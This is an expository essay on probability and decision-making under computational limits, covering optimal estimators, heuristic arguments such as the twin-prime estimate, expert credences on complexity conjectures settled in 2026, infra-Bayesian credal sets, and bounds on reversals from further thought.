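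An optimal estimator can be badly wrong about one instance. Optimality is defined by averages as instances grow in size, so changing the estimates on a negligible share of instances makes no difference. MacFie points out that the idea makes no sense for a problem with only one instance, because one of two very short programs, "print 0" and "print 1", is then perfect, even if nobody knows which. Judging by the worst case does not help, because always answering 1/2 is then optimal unless some program can solve the problem exactly. So a question has to be treated as part of a class of similar questions, and MacFie counts the choice of class among the sources of subjectivity. For example, 7614829 belongs both to the class of seven-digit numbers and to the class of numbers that friends offer bets on, which may contain fewer primes.

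### Passing every test in a class

Kosoy compares an estimator with its rivals. Dwork and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, instead ask whether a tester could tell outcomes simulated from a predictor's probabilities from real ones. The tester sees a randomly chosen individual, such as a patient, and either what really happened or the result of a coin flip weighted by the predictor's probability for that individual. The predictor satisfies outcome indistinguishability if every test in a stated class accepts real and simulated outcomes at rates that differ by at most ε.

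The definition also works for mathematical questions. Suppose a predictor gives every seven-digit number a 6% chance of being prime, and a test accepts if the number is even and the outcome is "prime". The test never accepts a real outcome, because no even seven-digit number is prime, but it accepts a simulated outcome about 3% of the time, since half the numbers are even and 6% of those come out "prime". A predictor that gives 0 to even numbers and 12% to odd ones passes this test but fails a similar one for multiples of 3. Each time the class of tests grows in this way, the predictor has to use another pattern.

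The tester can have more or less information. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes a version in which the tester sees the individual and the outcome but has no access to the predictor. Stricter versions let the tester see several samples or read the predictor's code. Dwork and colleagues write that if the class includes every efficient test, even a very sceptical scientist could not refute the predictions by observation alone. Observers limited to efficient tests cannot tell whether the outcomes are truly random or produced by a rule too hard to compute.

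The two approaches are mathematically close. The difference between a test's acceptance rates on real and simulated outcomes depends only on how strongly the predictor's errors correlate with something the test computes. Passing every efficient test therefore means having errors that no efficient program can detect, as Kosoy's optimal estimators do. The practical difference is that Dwork and colleagues let someone choose a small class of tests, and a predictor that passes those may still miss patterns outside the class.

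### Estimates that change with each argument

Both definitions judge credences by their results over many questions. Mathematicians also estimate single quantities, using arguments that fall short of proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study the principle of treating two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason not to, which underlies many such arguments.

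One example is estimating the number of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) below 100 million. A number near n has about a 1/ln n chance of being prime. If whether n is prime were independent of whether n + 2 is prime, the chance that both are prime would be about 1/(ln n)², and adding this up over all n below 100 million gives about 334,000 pairs.

But the two numbers are not independent. Both are odd half the time, whereas independence would make it a quarter, so the estimate doubles. Neither is a multiple of 3 in 1/3 of cases, whereas independence would make it 4/9, so the estimate then falls by a quarter. Every other prime gives a smaller correction.

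| Arguments included | Estimated pairs below 100 million |
|---|---|
| The density of primes | 334,000 |
| Also divisibility by 2 | 667,000 |
| Also divisibility by 3 | 500,000 |
| Also divisibility by 5 | 469,000 |
| Also divisibility by 7 | 456,000 |
| Also divisibility by every larger prime | 440,000 |

The fully corrected formula, which G. H. Hardy and John Littlewood published in 1923, gives 440,368 pairs, and the true count is 440,312. But the estimate did not improve at every step. The first was 24% too low, and the sound argument about odd numbers made it 51% too high. Someone who controlled which arguments a reasoner heard could therefore mislead it without giving it an unsound one.

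Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical expression and a list of such arguments and returns an estimate. It should meet coherence conditions, for instance that its estimate of a sum equals the sum of its estimates of the terms, and that it never contradicts a proof. Their main open problem is whether any such algorithm can accept the intuitively valid arguments without accepting spurious ones. They suggest starting with logical circuits, where the task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 by reasoning about its structure instead of trying random inputs.

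*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) later added the condition that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it expects a further argument to raise an estimate, it should raise the estimate now. The paper also discusses a no-coincidence principle, under which every mathematical expression has a heuristic argument that can adequately explain it.

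In 2025 Eric Neyman posed a more precise conjecture of this kind, about reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and a random circuit sends each to an output ending in n zeros with a chance of about 1 in 2ⁿ. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if a circuit sent none of these inputs to such an output. The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has a short explanation that an efficient program can check, and that for 99% of random circuits the program would reject any supposed explanation. A proof would support the idea that striking patterns have findable reasons, but it would not supply a heuristic estimator.

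A working heuristic estimator would help with one-off questions because it would need arguments but no class of similar cases. Until someone finds such an estimator, a reasoner has to weigh the arguments by judgement, as human experts do.

### How expert beliefs fared in 2026

Experts disagree about how far to trust that judgement. Barak (2012) argues in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity* that computer scientists should not stay agnostic about a conjecture just because nobody has proved it. He agrees with Scott Aaronson that P ≠ NP would already count as a law of nature in other sciences.

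Few experts have put numbers on such beliefs. Ryan Williams did so in 2018, in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, reports that Williams gave P ≠ NP only 80%. He gave even odds that two classes of problems solvable by very shallow circuits are the same. In Computational Complexity (2018), Fortnow called the remaining 20% for P = NP nearly 20% too high. Both had the same published evidence, but Fortnow was nearly certain that P ≠ NP. P versus NP is still open, so nobody can score either estimate. Williams's even odds on the circuit question are little help in judging his accuracy, since a credence of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 either way.

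Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, gave no numbers but recorded his beliefs before the answers came. In November 2026 he posted on Computational Complexity a document he had written two years earlier about the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two other widely believed conjectures on the fastest possible algorithms, one for 3SUM and one for all-pairs shortest paths. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the all-pairs problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network. He also included the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to find even slightly better approximations than the standard methods give.

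| What Gasarch believed | What AI systems proved in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 3SUM takes about n² steps | False: n^1.9992 is enough |
| All-pairs shortest paths takes about n³ steps | False for integer distances: n^2.9995 is enough |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis | False |
| The Unique Games Conjecture | True |

Gasarch counted one of his four conjectures as right. If he had been 90% sure of each, and the four had been independent, the chance of getting at most one right would have been under 0.4%. The evidence of overconfidence is weaker than it looks, because the sample is small and the cases are not independent. Anthropic's results on 3SUM and shortest paths came together and share one write-up. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis also refuted its strong version, so the strong version does not count as a fifth case.

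The settled cases are also not a random sample. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it received. False conjectures that a problem is hard will tend to be settled first, because one fast algorithm refutes such a conjecture, while a proof has to rule out every fast algorithm. Some beliefs that were harder to confirm also turned out to be right, including the widespread expectation that VP ≠ VNP.

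The 3SUM and shortest-path conjectures also failed by narrow margins. A prediction of "about n²" for 3SUM was wrong by 0.0008 in the exponent. That error would barely affect an estimate of how long a real list would take to process, but a reasoner that had bet on the exact conjecture would have lost its whole stake.

Guesses about timing were even less reliable. In 2006 Gasarch expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), he recalls thinking in January 2026 that it would take another 10 to 20 years, but OpenAI released its proof that October.

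Rules of thumb also have a mixed record. In Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), Gasarch discusses the habit of suspecting that a bound cannot be improved if it is a simple number. A 1976 method finds a travelling salesman tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, and some researchers thought 1.5 was optimal. In 2020 a new method lowered it by about 1/10³⁶. The exponent 2.25 for multiplying matrices also looked simple enough to be optimal, and a month after the post OpenAI proved that it is, for circuits that use only arithmetic. Gasarch admits on Computational Complexity that he had never considered that anyone might prove it.

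Statistics on past conjectures do not clearly do better. In 2012, Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette collected 144 conjectures, of which mathematicians had settled 60. They could not reject a simple model in which each open conjecture has a 1% chance of being settled each year, but they warned that the process changes too much over time to support firm conclusions. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* shows how much such forecasts depend on the choice of model. If 2% of open conjectures are settled each year, a rate that fits the data better when short-lived conjectures are left out, a conjecture that has stood for 100 years has a 36% chance of lasting another 50. If we instead assume that today is a random moment in the conjecture's lifetime, the chance is 67%.

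The events of 2026 show that experts can agree almost unanimously on a conjecture for decades and still be wrong. This is a reason to avoid credences very close to 0 or 1 when the support is mostly a history of failed attempts. The events do not show that expert credences in conjectures are worthless, or how to correct them.

### Coins, reference classes and one-off questions

With limited computing power, a reasoner may be unable to predict the answers to some logical questions better than chance. The next bit of a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator is one example, and remote decimal digits of pi seem to be another. The reasoner should give each possible bit a probability of 1/2 and each possible digit a probability of 1/10. These credences are precise even though the reasoner knows nothing about the particular answer, but they depend on the unproved assumption that no efficient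 method does better.

An attacker could put the defender in this position deliberately. Suppose the hostile program chooses its route using the last bit of a long calculation, and nobody can predict that bit faster than by doing the whole calculation. The defender's credence in an attack through the mail server should then be 0.5. At that credence the general defence has the higher expected value, so the defender does not need a robust rule to choose it, despite not knowing the route.

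Other questions, such as whether 7614829 is prime, have a usable reference class, a set of similar questions whose answers are known or easy to generate. If the hostile program came from a common family, and 600 of 1,000 earlier members had attacked through the mail server, a credence near 0.6 would be reasonable until further analysis distinguished this program from the rest. Kosoy's theory and Dwork and colleagues' theory both apply here, because each measures credences against a class of cases.

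A question that looks unique may still have a probability, as a coin toss does. Kurt Gödel gave the example of the claim that, for every n, at least one digit of pi between the n-th and the n²-th is not zero. As MacFie recounts, the logician George Boolos wondered how far someone would have to check before the probability of this claim exceeded 0.999. The presumption of independence gives an answer, even though the claim covers infinitely many cases. There is one digit to check for n = 2, five for n = 3 and eleven for n = 4. Checking n = 2 is enough, because the chance that the claim fails for some larger n is only about 1 in 100,000.

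One-off questions have neither an unpredictability argument nor a good class of comparable cases. P versus NP is the standard example. Kosoy also doubted that one can meaningfully assign a probability to the claim that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors), partly because nobody could say how long a bet on it would take to settle. The hostile program would be another such case if its design were new and the defender had no similar earlier programs to compare it with. A partial analysis might not help. Barak remarks in *Bayesianism, frequentism, and the planted clique* that stopping an arbitrary program before it finishes usually yields nothing useful, although some algorithms give increasingly good approximations as they run.

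Only these one-off questions are candidates for deep uncertainty. A reasoner can still assign one a probability, as Williams did for P versus NP, but Fortnow could assign a very different probability, and no theorem about optimal estimators shows which is right. More computing can move a question out of this group if it lets the defender simulate enough variants of the hostile program to form a reference class.

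## How computational limits could leave no single justified probability

A reasoner can always pick a number for a one-off question, so anyone arguing for deep uncertainty has to show that nothing justifies that number over nearby ones. Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators make the most developed case. They argue that a bounded reasoner cannot have a complete hypothesis about the world, because the world contains the reasoner itself and perhaps others as powerful, and simulating all of that would take more computation than the reasoner has. The true environment is then missing from its hypotheses, so its learning problem is not realizable.

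### When the true hypothesis is missing

A learner whose hypotheses leave out the true environment can still do well if one of them approximates it well. Laplace's rule of succession is the Bayesian forecast for someone who is certain they are watching independent flips of one coin and considers every bias equally likely. The rule fails to predict an alternating sequence, but the probability it gives each outcome still settles at the long-run frequency, 1/2. It does worse if the outcomes come in runs that double in length.

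| Run just ended | Heads and tails so far | Credence that the next flip repeats the last | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 head | 1 and 0 | 0.67 | 2 tails |
| 2 tails | 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 4 heads |
| 4 heads | 5 and 2 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 5 and 10 | 0.65 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 21 and 10 | 0.67 | 32 tails |

At the end of each run, the rule gives about 2/3 to the outcome that will not appear at all in the next run. It then favors the wrong outcome for about the first third of the new run, and these periods of error double in length as the runs do. The rule never settles, and no fixed bias describes the sequence well, because the share of heads swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. Still, the rule does slightly better than a constant credence of 1/2, since its average squared error over complete runs approaches 2/9, or about 0.22, compared with 0.25.

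Adding the doubling pattern to the hypotheses would solve this case, but a learner that faces other learners has a deeper problem. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may not belong to it. For example, if each player expects the other to repeat a fixed cycle of moves, both will watch for cycles and adapt, so neither will play a fixed cycle. Finding a general and natural class that contains its own learner is called the grain of truth problem, which remains open.

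One objection is that a learner can learn that a hypothesis is true without being able to run it. Suppose a sequence consists of the digits from one of two enormous calculations, and the learner knows that one produces only even digits and the other only odd ones. The learner can identify the calculation from a single digit, even if it could never carry out either one. Defenders of Kosoy's view accept this but consider such cases contrived. They doubt that anyone could write down a set of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe. And in the example, the learner still cannot predict the next digit, only whether it will be even or odd.

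### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Kosoy and collaborators propose that reasoners use hypotheses about properties of this kind. In their theory, infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a credal set. For instance, "every second bit is 0" is the set of all distributions in which every second bit is 0, with no constraint on the other bits. The reasoner evaluates a policy by its lowest expected value across the set.

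The reasoner does not expect the worst about everything, because it also has an ordinary prior over its hypotheses. A hypothesis under which every policy ends in the same disaster lowers the value of all policies equally, so it has no effect on the choice. Kosoy defends the worst-case rule on the grounds that, if the hypotheses are learnable and the true environment fits one of them, the reasoner will in the long run do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees. An infra-Bayesian has to assume only that the universe has some regularities that take little compute to model and are worth exploiting, whereas a Bayesian who can run only hypotheses that take little compute has to be certain that the universe itself can be simulated with little compute.

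Kosoy and Pathak study the theory in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees the outcome. A hypothesis assigns a credal set to each option, and in every round an adversary picks a distribution from the set for the chosen option. The value of an option x is

v(x) = the lowest expected reward from x over the distributions in its credal set.

Let V be the highest such value under the true hypothesis. The learner's regret after T rounds is T × V minus its expected total reward. (Unlike the regret in the minimax regret rule, this shortfall is added up over many rounds.) For one class of problems with a linear structure, Kosoy and Pathak found a polynomial-time learner whose regret grows roughly as √T. If the regret were exactly √T, the average shortfall would be 0.1 per round after 100 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

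A simpler version of their learner shows how this is possible. It starts with a narrow guess about the average outcomes that the adversary can produce and picks the option whose worst case looks best under that guess. It then plays that option for many rounds and widens the guess if the average outcome falls outside it. It never has to learn about outcomes that the adversary could produce but doesn't.

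However, Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalisations of this class are NP-hard, so a reasoner that gives up precise probabilities may still be unable to compute the robust choice.

A reasoner whose hypotheses all miss the truth does not have to use credal sets either. Logical inductors assign a single credence to every sentence, and their guarantees hold even if no trader has access to the truth. Kosoy objects that logical induction offers no useful guarantees to a reasoner whose actions affect what it observes. Another alternative is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and aims to do about as well as the best strategy in a fixed class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that this usually takes an infeasible amount of data when actions have lasting effects. The argument for credal sets here is therefore that they offer guarantees that are hard to get otherwise,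 which is weaker than showing that precise credences are unjustified.

### A predictor that chooses the question

An example from this school is meant to show that a bettor with precise credences can lose money. Suppose A and B are yes-or-no questions about two remote digits of pi. The bettor has credence 1/2 in "yes" for each and treats the answers as independent. A predictor with far more computing power knows both answers and can foresee how the bettor will bet. It asks one of the questions. The bettor may answer yes, answer no or decline. A right answer wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. At credence 1/2, either answer seems worth 5 cents on average.

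Here is what happens to a bettor who would answer yes to both questions:

| True answers | Probability | Question asked | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 1/4 | Either | +$1.10 |
| A yes, B no | 1/4 | B | −$1 |
| A no, B yes | 1/4 | A | −$1 |
| Both no | 1/4 | Either | −$1 |

The expected payoff is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, or −$0.475 per round. An infra-Bayesian can use a credal set in which each combination of answers has probability 1/4 but the predictor may choose questions in any way. For every pair of answers the bettor might plan, some distribution in this set gives an expected payoff of −$0.475. Declining pays $0 under every distribution in the set, so declining is the maximin choice.

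A Bayesian who models the predictor can also stop losing. Let q be the bettor's credence that the predictor chooses questions to make the bettor lose, and suppose that otherwise it chooses at random. The expected payoff from betting is then 0.05 − 0.525q, which is negative once q exceeds about 0.095. A bettor who began with q = 0.01 and won only 5 of the first 20 rounds would raise q to about 0.12 and stop betting. The bettor does not need to simulate the predictor to do this, because "I lose three bets in four, whatever I answer" is a very simple hypothesis.

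But the escape works only if the bettor treats its own answer as evidence. A bettor that takes the question as given and assumes its answer has no bearing on the truth must give "yes" or "no" a credence of at least 1/2, so betting on the likelier one always seems to be worth at least 5 cents. It keeps betting and losing however much it learns about the predictor. The bettor's answer does not change any digit of pi, but the predictor uses its forecast of that answer to choose which digit to ask about. A Bayesian who compares whole policies, such as always answering "yes" or never betting, can take this into account.

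A bettor does even better by choosing answers with a coin toss that the predictor cannot foresee. The bettor is then right half the time on any question and earns 5 cents a round on average. Maximin would rank this above declining, so the example also assumes that the bettor has no private source of randomness.

The example does reveal a gap in the argument from unpredictability. Even if 1/2 is the right credence for each remote digit of pi, it may not be right for a digit that someone else selected. The bettor also needs a credence about how the selection works. A credal set protects a bettor who has no idea how it works, but costs 5 cents a round if the selection is harmless. An infra-Bayesian that also considered random selection could reduce this cost by betting occasionally and stopping if it kept losing.

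### Bayesian updating when every model is wrong

Statisticians routinely work with a milder version of the problem, since almost every statistical model simplifies how the data arose. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, but the effect of a wrong model generally does not. Under certain conditions the learner settles on the version of its model closest to the truth by a standard measure, but its stated margins of error are unreliable.

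Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, illustrate this with a learner who considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% or 80% of the time, and starts with equal credence in each. If the coin is actually fair, the two hypotheses are equally wrong. Each head multiplies the learner's odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After 100 flips there is a 37% chance that the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 10, in which case the learner favours one hypothesis over the other by odds of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

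If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the 80% hypothesis is closer, and the learner eventually settles on it. But after 50 flips there is still about a 10% chance that it does not favour that hypothesis. If the coin really landed heads 80% of the time, the chance would be about 2 in a million. (Grünwald and van Ommen give 2 in 100,000, ten times what the binomial distribution implies.)

Their main experiments used linear regression, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of other variables. Only 4 of 50 candidate variables mattered. The learner averaged over models with different numbers of variables, all of which assumed that the noise was equally large everywhere. But about half the data points were exactly zero, with no noise at all, and the noise in the others had twice the variance that the best model assumed. Although the learner's models included the correct weights, its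 average squared error was about three times that of the best model until it had about 100 data points. It then recovered slowly, and with 100 candidate variables it needed far more data to do so. When the assumption about noise was correct, the extra variables did no harm.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, makes the learner update more cautiously:

new credence ∝ old credence × (probability of the data)^η,

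where η is at most 1 and SafeBayes chooses it by checking how well different values would have predicted the data so far. In the coin example, η = 1/2 would make each head double the odds instead of quadrupling them. SafeBayes predicted well in the experiments where standard updating failed. The researchers admit that they chose the data to cause trouble, and they leave open how often real data behave this way.

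In this experiment, a model that allowed the noise to vary would have solved the problem. A more general solution is to expand the model to include every mixture of its distributions, but for ordinary regression this means including mixtures with any number of components, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. Computational limits therefore help to explain why a reasoner uses a wrong model.

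SafeBayes still produces a single probability distribution, so wrong models do not by themselves call for credal sets. But it is one of many repairs, and Jewson describes others that replace the probability of the data with another measure of fit, often one less sensitive to outliers. When the model is wrong, different measures can give different estimates from the same data, and each needs a setting that determines how confident the result is. A statistician who could not justify one repair over the rest would be left with several distributions, which form a credal set.

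### Uncertainty that random sampling barely reduces

More observations usually reduce uncertainty about chance events, but they may do little to reduce uncertainty about a hard calculation. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) compares two tasks in which a buyer has to pick winners from ten securities that each pay $1 or nothing. In one, chance determines the payoffs, and the buyer sees 30 signals about each security. Each signal is correct with probability 0.7, so there is less than a 1% chance that most of the signals about a given security are wrong. Bayesian credences soon separate the winners from the losers.

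In the other task, the payoffs depend on a knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. A security pays $1 if its item belongs to the best packing. The limit is 265, and these are the items:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 31 | 141 | 46 | 30 | 74 | 105 | 119 | 160 | 59 | 71 |
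| Weight | 21 | 97 | 32 | 21 | 52 | 75 | 86 | 116 | 43 | 54 |

The best packing is items 2, 5 and 8, which weigh exactly 265 and are worth 375. Bossaerts and colleagues imagine a buyer who tries random packings and raises the credence of each item in the best packing found so far. After 30 tries, the buyer's credences still fluctuate, and the buyer can't tell which securities will pay.

There are 82 full packings, meaning sets to which no further item can be added. Bossaerts and colleagues state that each random try has a 1/82 chance of finding the best one, that 30 tries succeed only about 5% of the time, and that a 95% chance takes about 400 tries. These figures are inconsistent, because 30 independent tries at 1/82 each would succeed with probability 1 − (81/82)³⁰, or about 31%, and about 244 tries would give a 95% chance. Their main point still holds, since someone who listed all 82 packings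 would be certain to find the best.

This is a problem for random sampling more than for probability. If the buyer tried the packings in random order without repeating any, its credence that the best of the first k was the best overall should be precisely k/82, which rises steadily to 1. Reasoning about the problem helps even more. Items 1 to 5 have the highest value per unit of weight, and together they weigh 223 and are worth 322. Even if the buyer could cut up item 6, the next best, to fill the remaining 42 units, the total would be only 380.8. No packing can be worth more than 380, so a buyer who has found the packing worth 375 knows that it is at most 5 short of the best.

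Bossaerts and colleagues also question whether a bounded reasoner has precise credences. Savage's theory derives credences from preferences. Anyone whose ranking of all their options fits his axioms acts as if maximising expected value under a single probability distribution. But ten goods can form 1,024 bundles, and finding the best affordable bundle is a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A reasoner that cannot rank all its options lacks the complete preferences needed to derive a unique distribution. This weakens the claim that everyone who chooses sensibly already has precise credences, though a reasoner could still adopt some.

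People also struggle with knapsack problems, roughly in line with the theory. In one experiment that Bossaerts and colleagues describe, about 77% of participants found the best packing in the easiest problems, which people could solve by always adding the item with the highest value per unit of weight. About 7% succeeded in the hardest problems, where this method worked only after someone had already placed four items correctly. Participants usually started with the items that offered the most value for their weight and then made changes, rather than trying packings at random.

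Decision theorists have traditionally classified this kind of uncertainty as ambiguity, like that of Ellsberg's unknown urn. *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026), a review of two decades of research, reports that people do not treat it that way. Most of Ellsberg's bettors avoided the unknown urn, but people do not simply avoid hard problems, although they do not handle them as rational decision theory prescribes either. Human intuitions about urns are therefore weak evidence for how to treat hard calculations.

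### A complete model with unknown probabilities

Even a complete probabilistic model may not yield usable probabilities, because inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. *Longtermism and Computational Complexity* applies this result to catastrophes in the far future. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can determine for every Bayesian network whether a given catastrophe has any chance of happening. The essay concludes that a duty to guard against every possible catastrophe may give people no usable guidance.

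The essay itself raises the objection that people need answers only about a few events, such as nuclear war, for which special methods may exist. Another objection is that few decisions depend on whether a probability is exactly zero or just tiny.

Partly finished calculations provide a better argument for deep uncertainty. In a variant of the network example, suppose the hostile program will choose its route using a random number drawn at launch. Its code then fixes the probability of an attack through the mail server. The defender has time to trace the program for only 40% of the possible numbers, and half of these lead to the mail server, so the probability could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Nothing the defender has proved narrows this range, so the credal set assumed in the original example could come from such a calculation.

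If the defender picked the numbers at random, they are a fair sample, and with enough of them the probability is almost certainly close to 0.5. But if it traced the numbers that took the least time, the slow ones might lead somewhere else. The program's designer might even have hidden the main attack behind a long calculation. The defender should build the specialised defence if it expects more than about 58% of the slow numbers to lead to the mail server, but it may have no good reason to guess 50% rather than 65%.

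### Considerations that nobody has foreseen

The defender at least knows which numbers it has not traced. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, is concerned with possibilities that nobody has thought of. The argument is aimed at impartial altruists, who want to do whatever is best for everyone, however distant in space or time. It has three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on these grounds, people need some reason to expect that they would assign it a higher expected value if they could add up all its consequences.
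2. People whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse have no such reason.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any action is that coarse.

DiGiovanni concludes that nobody is justified in preferring any action on impartial altruistic grounds, though people can still have other reasons to act, such as honesty or compassion.

A history of reversals partly supports the third premise. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future. This person might have tried to spread Christianity by force and never thought of supporting science. In a more recent example, telling people that farmed animals are intelligent seems likely to reduce suffering, but it may lead them to switch to smaller animals and so eat more of them. DiGiovanni thinks such cases suggest that today's best judgements also depend on considerations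 nobody has found yet.

DiGiovanni represents the result as an imprecise expected value, a range with no best estimate inside it. A small improvement to one option would break a tie, but it may not settle a comparison with a range. At a credence of exactly 0.55, the two defences in the network example have the same expected value, so adding 1 to the specialised defence's expected value would favour it. If that value is instead a range from 20 to 80, adding 1 makes the range 21 to 81, which still extends above and below the general defence's 55.

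A Bayesian might draw a different conclusion from the same history. Suppose the evidence now favours action A over action B, m important considerations remain undiscovered, and each independently has probability r of reversing the verdict. The probability that the final verdict favours A is

(1 + (1 − 2r)^m) / 2.

With r = 0.3 and m = 5, this is about 0.505, so frequent reversals justify a precise credence barely above 1/2. The result exceeds 1/2 for any r below 1/2. If the stakes are the same either way, someone who is sure that r is below 1/2 can therefore prefer A without knowing r exactly or knowing m.

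Lewis, one of the critics DiGiovanni answers, similarly argues that people's judgements about what is best need only be slightly better than chance. DiGiovanni replies that there is no direct evidence that they are. Forecasters have done well at predicting politics over a few years, but the forces involved are familiar. People may also notice some kinds of consideration more than others, such as the ones they find interesting, so the considerations already found might not be a fair sample of the rest. In terms of the formula, DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can justify putting r below 1/2. If r were 0.6 and one consideration remained, the probability for A would be only 0.4.

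MacAskill and Nate Soares have suggested that unforeseen effects cancel out, because nobody knows which way they point. DiGiovanni responds that discovering one such effect should change what people expect of the others, which would break the symmetry. By itself this is not decisive, since a Bayesian can treat the unknown effects as balanced today and revise that view after a discovery. It has more force for people who have already made several discoveries, because those should already have shifted their expectations about the rest. (Soares also objects that people have to choose something anyway, but that concerns how to act on a range and not whether the range is justified.)

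According to Ngo, the argument would also undermine ordinary decisions, which people make without foreseeing everything. DiGiovanni answers that a comparison fails only when it depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. Nobody can list every way a sandwich might kill them, but people understand eating well enough, and have done it often enough, that the missing details don't matter.

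The medieval altruist mostly lacked facts, so that example is about empirical uncertainty. The argument applies to logical uncertainty when the overlooked consideration follows from what the reasoner already knows, as a chess player's overlooked reply follows from the position and the rules. Suppose the defender's analysis so far indicates that the hostile program will attack through the mail server, but finishing the analysis would take five more passes through the code. If each pass has a 10% chance of reversing the conclusion, the defender's credence in a mail server attack should be about 0.66, and the specialised defence has the higher expected value. If the chance is 30%, the credence should be about 0.505, and the general defence has the higher expected value. The defender could use a record of earlier analyses to judge which figure is closer, but would have to guess for the first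 program of its kind.

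## Expected value or a robust rule for a reasoner that must stop thinking

A defender still has to build one of the two defences, even if it can only guess how often further analysis would reverse its conclusions. Nate Soares argues that Knightian uncertainty is nothing special, because the term describes two ordinary limits of a bounded Bayesian, who has to act on a best guess anyway.

The first limit is failing to think of the right hypotheses. Soares considers whether there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 70 years. An event nobody has imagined may decide the question, but a person can still ask whether such events would, on the whole, make a cure more or less likely. Someone with no reason to expect either can keep a credence of 0.5 and expect it to change a great deal.

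The second limit is being unable to find a precise credence by introspection. Someone may know that a Tyrannosaurus lived between 66 and 67 million years ago and feel unable to say anything about the minute it was born. Soares thinks that if the world's survival depended on their naming a minute that the birth was equally likely to come before or after, they should give their best guess.

This shows that people sometimes have to choose, but they don't need a single credence to do so. In the network example, maximin over the range from 0.2 to 0.8 also gives a definite choice. Soares accepts that someone who uses maximin can treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, and he considers separately whether maximin is a good rule.

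His point about changeable credences does more to weaken the case for robust rules. A Bayesian who expects a credence to change a lot has reason to think longer, gather information or keep options open, and can justify all of these by their expected value.

### The chance that further thought reverses a choice

Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, gives a formula for how likely such a change is to reverse a decision. Let v be a reasoner's current estimate of how much better one action is than another, and let V* be the estimate it would reach after unlimited thought. West assumes that the estimates have no predictable drift, like a logical inductor's prices in the long run, so the reasoner expects V* to equal v on average.

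Let R be the average of (V* − v)². Without drift, R is also the expected total of the squares of all future revisions, because the cross terms between revisions average to zero. If v is positive, then

probability that V* is 0 or less ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R).

This is an application of Cantelli's inequality, which has a short proof. Let X = V* − v, so X has an average of 0 and an average square of R. A reversal requires X ≤ −v. For any positive number u, a reversal then makes (X − u)² at least (v + u)². The average of (X − u)² is R + u². A quantity that is never negative cannot reach a given level with a probability greater than its average divided by that level, so

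probability of a reversal ≤ (R + u²) / (v + u)².

Choosing u = R/v makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and it becomes R/(R + v²), which equals 1/(1 + v²/R).

The bound holds whatever the shape of the distribution, so it is often much higher than the actual chance. The table compares it with the chance if V* is normally distributed.

| Lead v, as a multiple of √R | Upper bound on the chance of reversal | Chance if V* is normal |
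|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 20% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.13% |

In the network example, the specialised defence has an expected value of 60 and the general defence 55, so v = 5. Unlimited thought would reveal whether S is true. V* would be 45 with probability 0.6 and −55 with probability 0.4, so

R = 0.6 × 40² + 0.4 × 60² = 2,400.

The bound is 1/(1 + 25/2,400), or about 0.99, although the true chance of a reversal is 0.4. The bound also has to hold for very lopsided cases with the same v and R, such as one where V* is 0 with probability 0.99 and 485 with probability 0.01.

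A likely reversal is no objection to maximising expected value. Suppose the specialised defence were worth 200 if S is true, and the defender's credence in S were 0.3. The expected value would still be 60 and the lead still 5, but the chance of a reversal would be 0.7. Building the specialised defence would probably turn out to be a mistake, but the large gain if S is true would more than make up for that risk. The prospect of a reversal matters when the defender is deciding whether to keep thinking. If it has to stop, the expected value already accounts for that prospect.

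### Whether the remaining movement can be known

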